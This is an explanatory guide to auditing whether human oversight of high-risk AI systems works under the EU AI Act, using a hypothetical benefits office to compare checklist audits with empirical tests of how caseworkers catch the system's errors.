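# How to audit whether human oversight of AI systems works

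## What human oversight is and what an audit of it must show

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring it and intervening when it errs or creates a risk. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for every system it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific rules. Companies also often promise human oversight in their policies.

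Auditors have to judge whether the people watching an AI system prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. They can do a checklist audit, comparing documents, staffing, training and controls with a list of required items. Or they can do an empirical test, observing what these people do when the system is right and when it is wrong, either during normal work or in an experiment.

### A benefits office

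In a hypothetical benefits office, 1,000 people apply for support every month. An AI system recommends a decision on each application, and twelve caseworkers review the recommendations before any letter goes out. Five per cent of the recommendations are wrong, so each month there are 50 wrong recommendations and 950 correct ones. Each caseworker reviews about 83 files a month, of which roughly four contain a wrong recommendation.

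The caseworkers are the overseers: people whom the office has assigned to monitor the system and who can override or stop it. The company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The office, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. (The Act's definition of a provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page reproduces, also covers a body that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name. An office that commissioned and branded its own software could therefore hold both roles.)

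Calling a recommendation wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with, known as the ground truth. In the office, the ground truth is the decision that follows from applying the entitlement rules to the applicant's real circumstances. Anyone with the payslips can work out the correct decision under an income rule, but two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether someone has looked hard enough for a job. When they disagree, it is unclear whether the system made an error. A real office would also have to find out the system's error rate, which is given in this example.

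The obvious hazard is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is especially likely when a system works well, because people then have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad seems to follow for a while, they become careless. In the benefits office, a caseworker who accepts every recommendation unread will be right 19 times out of 20 and will finish her cases early. About once a week she will pass on a mistake, probably without hearing of it.

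### What the EU AI Act requires

The office's system is high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a collection of worked examples, includes nearly the same case, in which a system analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The system is still high-risk even with a human at the end of the process.

Article 14 deals mainly with the provider. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that one could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. The provider may build them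 into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies. The caseworkers might need to know that it handles self-employed applicants badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
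- Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "refuse, 0.7", the caseworkers should know what the 0.7 measures.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These demands differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can check for a stop button in a minute, but Sterz and colleagues object that a proper understanding of a system's limitations is open to a great deal of interpretation. They also find it odd that the list singles out automation bias when exhaustion, motivation and several other biases matter too. That item is weaker than it looks because it concerns only awareness. A caseworker can pass a quiz on automation bias and still accept recommendations without reading them.

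Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" in paragraph 1 as requiring measures that can reduce risk to at least some minimum degree. On that reading, a provider could supply something under each of the five headings and still not meet the requirement. They expect that the courts will have to decide what the word means.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, the use of AI to recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt many of the settings where these systems are likely to be used. The benefits office does not use remote biometric identification,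 so this paragraph does not require it to assign a second caseworker to each file.

Under Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's core duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matters because, although the provider can put an override button on the screen, the deployer decides how many minutes a caseworker gets for each file and whether an override needs a supervisor's signature. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system-generated logs that they control, generally for at least six months.

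These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 amendments made by the Digital Omnibus, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including benefits decisions, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An office that already runs its system may have longer. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page, the Act applies to systems already in service before the high-risk rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. European organisations were still drafting the harmonised standards meant to fill in the detail when the European Ombudsman published *Commission asked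 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November.

### When oversight counts as effective

The Act does not define effective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, defines it by its outcome, the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" arising from the system's operation.

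To judge whether caseworkers at the benefits office reduce harm, an auditor needs some idea of what would have happened to the applicants without them. The auditor also needs to consider how severe the errors are, as well as how many were caught. Caseworkers who catch forty small overpayments but miss ten families wrongly refused their rent money have caught many errors but may have prevented very little of the harm.

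Gaube and colleagues describe three grades of effectiveness, each harder to achieve than the last. The first is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. If the office's system goes down, or returns a file marked "cannot assess", the caseworkers decide by hand. They must know the situation well enough to step in safely. Handover doesn't catch the 50 wrong recommendations, because they look just like the other 950.

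Error detection requires the overseer to recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable from the information she has, whether she is able to detect it, and whether the available intervention works.

The most demanding grade is synergy. Here overseers step in on wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone, up to the point where people and system together do better than either would alone. The office shows why this is harder than catching errors. Suppose the caseworkers catch 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations but also overturn 40 of the correct ones. Twenty of the system's errors slip through, the staff add 40 of their own, and 60 wrong decisions go out. Without any review there would have been 50. An auditor who looked only at the 30 catches would report a success. (If the errors differ in severity, the 60 could still be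 the better outcome, which is one more reason to ask what each mistake does to the applicant.)

Gaube and colleagues also argue that a single layer of oversight is often not enough. They propose at least three: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's behaviour in aggregate, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual obligations. In one of their examples, a hiring system scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio leads to bad transcripts, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these can lower the score. A hiring manager can set aside the score of one applicant with a crackling microphone. A technician who compares scores across groups is better placed to notice that the system scores a whole group too low, and a compliance officer judges whether the reported problem is one of fairness. Similarly, a caseworker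 in the benefits office who sees four wrong recommendations a month is unlikely to notice that the errors cluster among the self-employed. An audit that examines only the twelve caseworkers will not show whether anyone is looking for patterns across all 1,000 files.

In this framework, one person may be both a user of the system and its overseer, as the caseworkers are. Sterz and colleagues see a possible conflict between these roles. For example, a hiring manager must find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, and these duties may conflict. A caseworker with a monthly target for closed files is in much the same position.

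Sterz and colleagues approach effectiveness from the overseer's side. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or if overrides go to a queue nobody reads. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and which action would help. A caseworker who sees the recommendation but not the applicant's documents hardly has it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. Malice is the extreme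 failure, but a more ordinary one is a caseworker who lets doubtful recommendations through because every override requires a report.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can end up using overseers as scapegoats for failures that began elsewhere. If the office gave a caseworker ninety seconds and no access to the documents, it cannot fairly blame her for letting the wrongful refusal through.

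The Act covers some of the four conditions better than others. Sterz and colleagues match the abilities to override and stop the system with causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand and interpret it with epistemic access. Article 26(2) relates to epistemic access and causal power. Little in the Act corresponds directly to fitting intentions, so auditors who take their questions only from the Act may not check whether the office rewards its caseworkers for agreeing with the system.

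Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They say an overseer must be effective enough for her context, but they don't specify how much of each condition that requires. This makes the conditions hard to audit from documents alone. For example, an overseer's knowledge is sufficient if it lets her act against the risk, and a training certificate is weak evidence of that. Auditors eventually have to check whether the caseworkers recognise a bad recommendation when they get one.

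### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues place methods of checking compliance on a continuum from simple checklists to empirical tests. Their sample checklist items come almost directly from Article 14: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, the overseer has been adequately trained on the system's capacities and limitations, and there is a stop button. An auditor could get through such a list at the benefits office quickly, and auditors already work this way in other fields. But a checklist audit can certify oversight that does not work, because all three items could be true of an office whose caseworkers catch five of 50 wrong recommendations.

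Making the list longer is of limited help. One could keep adding requirements, such as on the overseers' skills or the maximum shift length, and Langer and colleagues see no clear answer to how often an auditor should recheck them.

In an empirical test, the office's caseworkers might review applications for a set period while researchers record whether they notice the wrong recommendations and override them correctly. Researchers could also compare different arrangements, such as several ways of explaining a recommendation on the screen. These tests give direct evidence of the oversight's effect, but they are expensive because someone with training in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design and interpret them, and reliable conclusions often take several studies. Findings about benefits applications may not hold for credit scoring, let alone for self-driving cars, where the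 overseer must stay alert for hours. The office might also have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff, and nobody has settled how often.

Some difficulties affect both methods. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so some of the harms the Act is meant to prevent have no agreed ground truth to test against or write into a checklist. It is also not obvious how to measure whether someone "understands" a system. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if the organisation can justify its choices after the fact. Small firms without a compliance department would have little idea whether they complied.

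All this comes from a short position paper that reports no audits or experiments, so its claim that checklists can pass failing oversight rests on argument. The argument is fairly strong, because the sample checklist items show little about how anyone behaves. The paper also tentatively suggests combining the methods, with auditors adding an empirical test where a checklist doesn't give a sufficiently clear result. That rule could miss failing oversight. The office whose caseworkers catch five errors out of 50 would pass every checklist item, and because that result is clear, the auditors wouldn't test the caseworkers.

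## How a checklist audit is built and carried out

To build a checklist audit, an auditor turns each legal duty into statements that an office either satisfies or doesn't. Laws are rarely written that way. Article 14, for example, obliges a provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but an auditor can't observe awareness directly. The auditor has to choose visible signs that the organisation has done its duty, such as a training record or a warning on the screen. Much of the judgement goes into choosing these signs, before anyone visits the office.

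After writing the items, the auditor decides what evidence would satisfy each one, reads the office's documents, watches the software in use, interviews staff, grades every item and reports the gaps.

### From the legal text to a grade

Automation bias makes a good worked example because the duty is vague and two organisations share it: the provider under Article 14(4)(b), and the benefits office through its duty under Article 26(2) to assign trained people. So the auditor writes two items:

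- **Provider:** The instructions for use explain automation bias and describe the kinds of application on which this system makes errors that are hard to notice.
- **Office:** Every caseworker who reviews recommendations completed training on automation bias before her first review, and again within the past twelve months.

The office's item includes several decisions that are not in the Act. The auditor added the repeat session because "remain" suggests that one course at the start of the job isn't enough, but the twelve-month interval is a guess, and another auditor might choose six or twenty-four. A vaguer item, such as "staff receive training on automation bias", would stay closer to the law but be much easier to pass.

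The evidence for the office's item is a staff list, dated attendance records, the training material and some interviews. The auditor needs the staff list because attendance records only show who came. It is also best to write the grading rule before seeing any evidence, or a friendly visit may soften it. One possible rule is:

- **Met:** all twelve caseworkers have up-to-date training, the material uses examples from this system, and every caseworker interviewed can explain automation bias and name a type of file on which the system tends to be wrong.
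- **Partly met:** at least nine have up-to-date training, but the office falls short of "met" in some respect.
- **Not met:** anything less.

Suppose the records show that nine of the twelve caseworkers have up-to-date training. Two joined after the last session and one was on leave. The training covers automation bias in a single slide, with an example from aviation. The auditor interviews five caseworkers. Four explain automation bias correctly, but none of the five can name a type of file on which the system tends to be wrong. The auditor grades this "partly met". The report lists the gaps (three caseworkers without up-to-date training, no example from the system they use, no knowledge of where it tends to be wrong) and gives each one a person responsible and a deadline.

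The office would have passed the vaguer item on the same evidence. A grade therefore means little to a reader who can't see the item's wording and the rule behind it, so the report should include both.

### Documents, screens and interviews

Documents are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can settle some questions without a visit. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, and so would have to read about 21 pages a minute. An auditor can do the same calculation for the benefits office. If a typical file has 40 pages and the rota allows six minutes per file, a caseworker would need to read almost seven pages a minute, and the office fails the item on workload whatever its training records show. Documents are less useful for positive findings,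 because a generous rota shows that caseworkers could read the files, but not that they do.

An auditor can also check timing on paper. The AEPD points out that some decisions take effect too soon for anyone to step in, for example when the person affected is about to board a flight. At the office, the auditor would look at the workflow settings to see whether the refusal letter waits for the caseworker or goes out automatically after a day.

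The auditor should look at the screen that reviewers use. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), recommends going through the assessment process with a reviewer to see what she sees. The order of information matters because people tend to hold on to the first piece they get. Colour also matters, since a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none. If the software shows "refuse, 0.7" in red above the payslips, a caseworker may already lean towards refusing before she opens the file. The auditor should also count the steps needed to accept or override a recommendation. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a ten-field form, the auditor should report the difference, which the user manual probably won't mention.

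Interviews help establish whether overseers can use the authority they have on paper. In one of the AP's examples, a manager receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. He sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to change anything in the system. The AEPD describes subtler pressures. An organisation might limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or make life harder for reviewers who dispute them. Few organisations would put this in writing, so the auditor, not the office manager, should choose whom to interview and should talk to them without their supervisors in the room.

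Sometimes the sources conflict. The manual might let caseworkers override the system freely, while three of the five interviewed say they need a supervisor's signature. The auditor should then grade the practice and report the conflict as a separate finding.

Adding up the grades at the end can hide a single failure that makes oversight ineffective. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer must meet all four of their conditions, so good training can't make up for an override button that does nothing. An office that meets 38 of 40 items may still have no working oversight if the button is one of the two it fails.

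### What regulators ask for

Auditors don't have to write every item from scratch, because several authorities have published lists. Most of these come from data protection law, whose requirements differ slightly from the AI Act's. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, so data protection authorities check whether a person's part in a decision is real or token. Much of the evidence they look for is also what an auditor would want under Article 14 of the AI Act.

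The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* so that they can assess themselves. Many of its roughly forty tick-boxes concern arrangements, such as documented roles, a maximum workload for each shift, and a right to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. Others require the institution to measure how its staff perform, by periodically testing their decisions without the system's help, recording their average reaction time, and regularly inserting anomalies to see how they respond.

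An institution can tick some boxes on the EDPS checklist only by running a test. But the tick shows only that someone measured the reaction time, for example, and not how long it was. The EDPS names no evidence for most boxes and did not design the list as a formal compliance tool, so an auditor who borrows from it has to supply the evidence and the pass marks.

The EDPS also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risk. Without this warning, auditors might take a long list of overrides as a sign that oversight is working well.

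ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, is closer to an auditor's working paper. Each entry pairs a control with the risk it addresses and then lists ways to meet the regulator's expectations. Several of these leave a paper trail:

- a log of overrides, with the reasons for each;
- a test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance;
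- job descriptions that reflect reviewers' independence and reporting lines;
- reports of test results to senior management.

The test plan covers errors in the AI system's output, so an office could have an excellent plan and still know little about its reviewers. The ICO suggests checking the reviewers with a "mystery shopping" exercise that uses deliberately misleading information, but lists this as an option to consider.

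The toolkit also covers a risk mostly missing from the other lists, that reviewers' mistakes can get back into the system. If the benefits office sends its caseworkers' decisions to the provider as training data, one careless caseworker could make future recommendations worse for everybody. The ICO expects organisations to log what reviewers decided and why, and to have a way to re-review or overturn a "rogue" reviewer's decisions.

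The AP's document consists largely of explanations and open questions, and the AP states that it is "not a checklist". Its four chapters cover the human, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. A typical question is how much time assessors usually have for each outcome. The AP gives no target because it thinks the right amount depends on the context. That seems sensible, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgment, and two auditors who ask the same question at the same office may well reach different grades.

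Some of the questions would be hard to turn into tick-boxes. For example, the AP recommends looking at how people in the organisation talk about the algorithm. An office manager who introduces it to new staff as "more accurate than any of us" could undermine their training on automation bias. The document also covers algorithmic aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate than people. Article 14 doesn't mention this, though a caseworker with a strong aversion could overturn dozens of correct recommendations.

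Spain's AI agency, AESIA, starts from the AI Act itself. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) lists 32 documents that could help show compliance. Twenty come from the provider, eleven from the deployer and one from both. Sixteen of the documents form eight pairs, one for each of eight topics ranging from risk management to cybersecurity. In each pair, the deployer writes down its requirements and the provider supplies manuals that explain how the system meets them. Another eight documents are manuals for the monitoring interface, one for each topic.

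Only the last eight of the 32 documents deal directly with human oversight. They cover the governance model, the level of human involvement in each decision, the means of stopping the system, and a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose. For that mode, AESIA lists the provider's manuals but no record of how the deployer's staff responded to the errors. An office could assemble all 32 documents without measuring how often its caseworkers were right.

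The guide's discussion of records offers more useful evidence. One of its running examples is a system that proposes amounts of aid for families, with an official who must validate each amount. AESIA wants the system to record both the amount it proposed and the amount the official set. An auditor at the benefits office could then at least see which officials never depart from the recommendation.

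The four sources treat automation bias quite differently:

| Source | What it has on automation bias | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| EDPS | A tick-box for training that addresses it | The training material |
| ICO | A mention as one cause of review that isn't meaningful, and a general expectation of adequate training | Override log, caseloads, training records |
| AP | Advice on training, interface design and the way staff talk about the algorithm | The screen, in use by a reviewer, and decisions made before the reviewer sees the output |
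| AESIA | Training with an evaluation, and the forced error mode | Governance documents and the provider's manuals |

The office's single slide would probably be enough to tick the EDPS item. It would count for less under the AP's approach, where an auditor might ask a caseworker to decide a few cases before seeing the system's answers, then compare the caseworker's decisions with those answers. Neither the EDPS nor the ICO includes a grading scale with its list, so the auditor has to write one.

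### Finding out who is responsible

These lists work best when the auditor already knows who oversees what. An auditor can find this out with the template that Gaube and colleagues propose, a form with three parts. The first describes the task, including its goals and risks, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. The second describes the oversight, including its purpose, tools, personnel (with their skills and authority) and reporting lines. The third sets out the process in four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The template's users fill in the second and third parts separately for each relevant type of oversight (real-time, systemic or compliance).

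The form produces no grade, and Gaube and colleagues describe its bullet points as examples that users may change or leave out. It helps an auditor mostly by showing which boxes the users cannot fill in. At the benefits office, the real-time part is easy to complete because the twelve caseworkers look at every recommendation and can override it. Under systemic oversight, the form calls for details of who watches the system's behaviour across all 1,000 applications, what signals that person receives and how often. If the office manager names the provider and the provider names the office, the auditor has a finding before using any checklist.

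Gaube and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the template to the hiring system that scores recorded interviews. Writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other, which is known as diffusion of responsibility. The completed form lists three oversight roles, and the overlap is clearest between the technician and the compliance officer. Both may stop the system or send a warning to the others instead, largely at their own discretion. A technician who notices low scores for one group of applicants could therefore warn the compliance officer and wait, while the compliance officer waits for the technician to fix it. This arrangement would have passed a checklist item such as "the organisation has designated overseers".

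There is little evidence for the template so far. Sub-teams of the paper's co-authors completed it for four domains (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics) and found that it clarified responsibilities and raised risks that people might otherwise have overlooked, but they did not compare it with another method. Detailed answers also required people with different kinds of expertise, so an auditor working alone may get less out of the template.

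### The draft standards

Choices such as the twelve-month training interval are stopgaps until a standard settles them. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the requirements covered by a harmonised European standard if it conforms to that standard and the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, did not come out until October 2026.

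The most relevant standard here is prEN 18229-3, a draft on human oversight. Human oversight originally shared a standard with logging and transparency but now has its own part. AESIA's December 2025 guide still refers to the earlier version. DIN, the German standards body, lists the publication date as 7 August 2026 on its page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry, during which anyone may comment, ends on 7 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists the standard as under development.

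DIN's published contents list includes several headings relevant to auditors, such as "Reaction timeframe" (clause 5.2.2) and "Overload and conflict" (5.2.5). Clause 5.5 covers automation bias and human factors, with sub-clauses on awareness of automation bias (5.5.1) and testing for it (5.5.2). Other clauses cover situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and measures that the provider leaves to the deployer.

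The separate heading for testing is encouraging, since Article 14 mentions only awareness. But the heading alone doesn't show whether the sub-clause requires a test or only recommends one, who would take part, or what result would count as a pass. The sub-clause takes up only part of page 21. If it does require a test, the checklist item would be that the provider has tested for automation bias, and the evidence would be a test report.

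That report might still have little to do with the twelve caseworkers. The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, mainly providers, according to the scope statement on the British standards body's page for it (BSI, *AI trustworthiness framework*). A provider could run the test with its own volunteers, on its own premises, long before the benefits office buys the system. The German technology association VDE expected guidance on deployers' measures and on the competence overseers need, but as information for the provider to put in the instructions for use. VDE was describing plans from when human oversight was still in part 1.

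The final text may be published with known objections unresolved. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up a set of delayed AI standards. If one of these drafts passes its enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and address any comments in the next version. Their announcement doesn't name prEN 18229-3 among these standards.

ISO/IEC is also developing an international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105. The draft was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. According to ISO/IEC, it gives guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems for all types of organisation, which would include a benefits office. Because it is guidance, an auditor could take ideas from it but would find it hard to use as a basis for passing or failing an organisation. Following it also wouldn't create a presumption of conformity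 under the AI Act unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

### Who assesses conformity

Harmonised standards matter to providers in practice because, for some systems, they determine who does the conformity assessment. The Act requires this assessment before a provider places a high-risk system on the market or puts it into service, and Article 43 specifies who carries it out.

For most uses in Annex III, including benefits decisions, the provider assesses itself through a procedure called internal control, which resembles a checklist audit in which the auditor works for the company being audited. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, including Article 14, and checks that its design process matches the documentation. No outside body has to review the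 result before the system goes on sale, although authorities can ask for the documents later.

The rules for biometric systems are stricter. Providers may choose internal control only if they have shown that they meet the requirements by applying harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. The delay to standards such as prEN 18229-3 could therefore oblige a company that sells face recognition to pay for an outside assessment, while the company behind the benefits system may assess itself with or without a standard. AI in products covered by Annex I generally goes through the assessment that the product's own legislation already requires.

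A conformity assessment covers the system as the provider supplies it. The provider has to carry out a new assessment if it later modifies the system substantially, but the existing assessment remains valid if the office halves the time for each file or replaces six of its twelve caseworkers. Article 43 doesn't require anyone to visit the office, so a checklist audit of the caseworkers will happen only if the office commissions one or an authority decides to investigate.

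## What a passed checklist leaves unproved

Suppose the benefits office commissions a checklist audit of its caseworkers and passes every item. That could mean that the office has certain controls, that people use them, or that they reduce harm to applicants. A sentence such as "the office has human oversight" doesn't distinguish between these claims, and most checklist items support only the first.

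The stop button is the clearest case. An auditor can press it and watch the system halt, which proves that it exists and works. It is harder to say whether a caseworker would ever press it. If the log shows no presses in two years, perhaps nothing went badly wrong, or perhaps nobody noticed when it did. The button also has little bearing on the office's ordinary problem. No one would halt the whole system over a single doubtful file, so all 50 wrong recommendations could go out each month with the button in perfect order. (Halting the system can even do harm, if applications pile up and people wait longer for their rent money.)

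A training record proves that staff attended a course. It doesn't show whether they check the payslips on their eightieth file of the month.

A written right to override is a little easier to test, because the software usually logs overrides and the auditor can count them. But a high count doesn't show that the overrides were correct. If caseworkers fix 30 wrong recommendations a month but overturn 40 correct ones, the log shows 70 overrides, yet they send out 10 more wrong decisions than the system would have made alone.

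| Item | What it proves | What would show that people use the control | What would show that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Someone can halt the system | A record of presses, or a drill | Staff halt the system when it fails, and applicants are better off for it |
| Training record | Staff attended the course | Caseworkers apply the course to real files | They catch more wrong recommendations than before, without rejecting more correct ones |
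| Written right to override | The office's rules allow overrides | The override log and interviews | Overrides correct more harm than they cause |

Published checklists for the AI Act tend to check whether oversight exists rather than whether it works. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have adequate training. One of the checks in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is that oversight mechanisms are "defined and documented".

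### What oversight policies assume about people

Anyone who concludes that a control reduces harm because it exists is assuming that people can do what it requires. Ben Green disputes this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms. The evidence he reviews on overrides, explanations and training suggests that people often can't.

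Green argues that these policies also cause harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because everyone can point to the person at the end of the process. It also helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability. At the benefits office, the vendor could say its system only makes recommendations, and the office could say a caseworker approved the refusal. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that organisations create an illusion of control when they give overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm. If this is right, a passed checklist could leave applicants worse off than no audit, because it would give that illusion official approval.

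The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) breaks the problem into twelve flawed assumptions, in three groups:

- **About the technology:** The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand over to a person when a case is unusual.
- **About people and technology together:** Automation does not influence human judgment. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Overseers have the authority to decide. People and machines work better together than apart. Overseers have adequate means of overriding the system. Transparency and explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.
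- **About people:** Overseers know what to do. They are able to do it. They have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

A checklist item on the right to override is based on the assumption that people who have this authority on paper can use it in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives a counterexample from Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

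Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices and, according to the EDPS, in theory had the power and understanding to override them. Many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. A checklist item on training or authority would have missed this problem, though one on performance targets might have caught it.

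These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it does, because the EDPS picked them as examples of failure. Some of the sourcing is also thin, such as the account of IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, Watson for Oncology, which relies on a Medium blog post. The claim about explanations needs particular care because the EDPS later recommends explainable systems and cites research on both sides. Explanations that satisfy the checklist item "the system explains its recommendations" could therefore either help or harm oversight.

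Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical support for its proposed form of human oversight. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved. The EDPS also favours public evaluation and approval before deployment, as a complement to human oversight.

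Under a checklist regime, an office with the right documents is presumed to have oversight until somebody shows otherwise. Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the office, which would have to show that caseworkers with this screen and this much time can catch the system's errors. The twelve caseworkers may well be able to, since comparing an income figure with a payslip is easier than many tasks governments give overseers. Green's general evidence doesn't establish whether these caseworkers can do it, but it is a good reason not to assume that they can.

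Evidence would be hard to get before the office adopts the system, because there is no live use to study. The office would have to run a trial or use results from elsewhere, and Langer and colleagues warn that such findings may not transfer. Public review could also become a formality if a committee approves a long technical file without reading it. It is unclear what democratic approval would mean for a private employer.

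### Automated decisions that employers took for human ones

Private employers provide some of the best recent evidence that people may not use the controls they have. The UK regulator gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for ICO's *Recruitment rewired* and published the report on 31 March 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The report's main finding is that many of the employers were probably making solely automated hiring decisions. Under UK data protection law, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and the employer must then provide extra safeguards.

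Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. According to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, they generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually select who went through. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all of the scores, but in practice reads the green candidates first, may review some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

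This employer would probably pass a checklist, because the manager has the training, the information and the power to advance a red candidate. The manager also reviews green candidates properly, so an auditor who watched a few of those reviews would be reassured. But the review gives almost no protection to the candidates who need it, those the tool has wrongly marked red. The benefits office could have the same gap if caseworkers read borderline files closely but accept anything marked "refuse, 0.9" without checking it.

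The findings are limited because the employers took part voluntarily and the work, according to the ICO, was neither an audit nor an investigation. It also did not examine outcomes (chapter *Key findings*), so nearly all of the red candidates may have been unsuitable. The report is therefore evidence about whether people use a control, but it provides little evidence about how much harm resulted.

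Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that an organisation can meet the EU AI Act's duties on automation bias and overseers' training and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. They base this on the EU Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. On their reading, the court asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. A checklist based on the AI Act would miss this reliance on the score if it recorded only that power.

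### A duty to make people aware

Laux and Ruschemeier focus on Article 14(4)(b), which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. To their knowledge, it is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify and just put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. An auditor could easily tick that off. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which would mean little if nobody assessed whether the warning worked.

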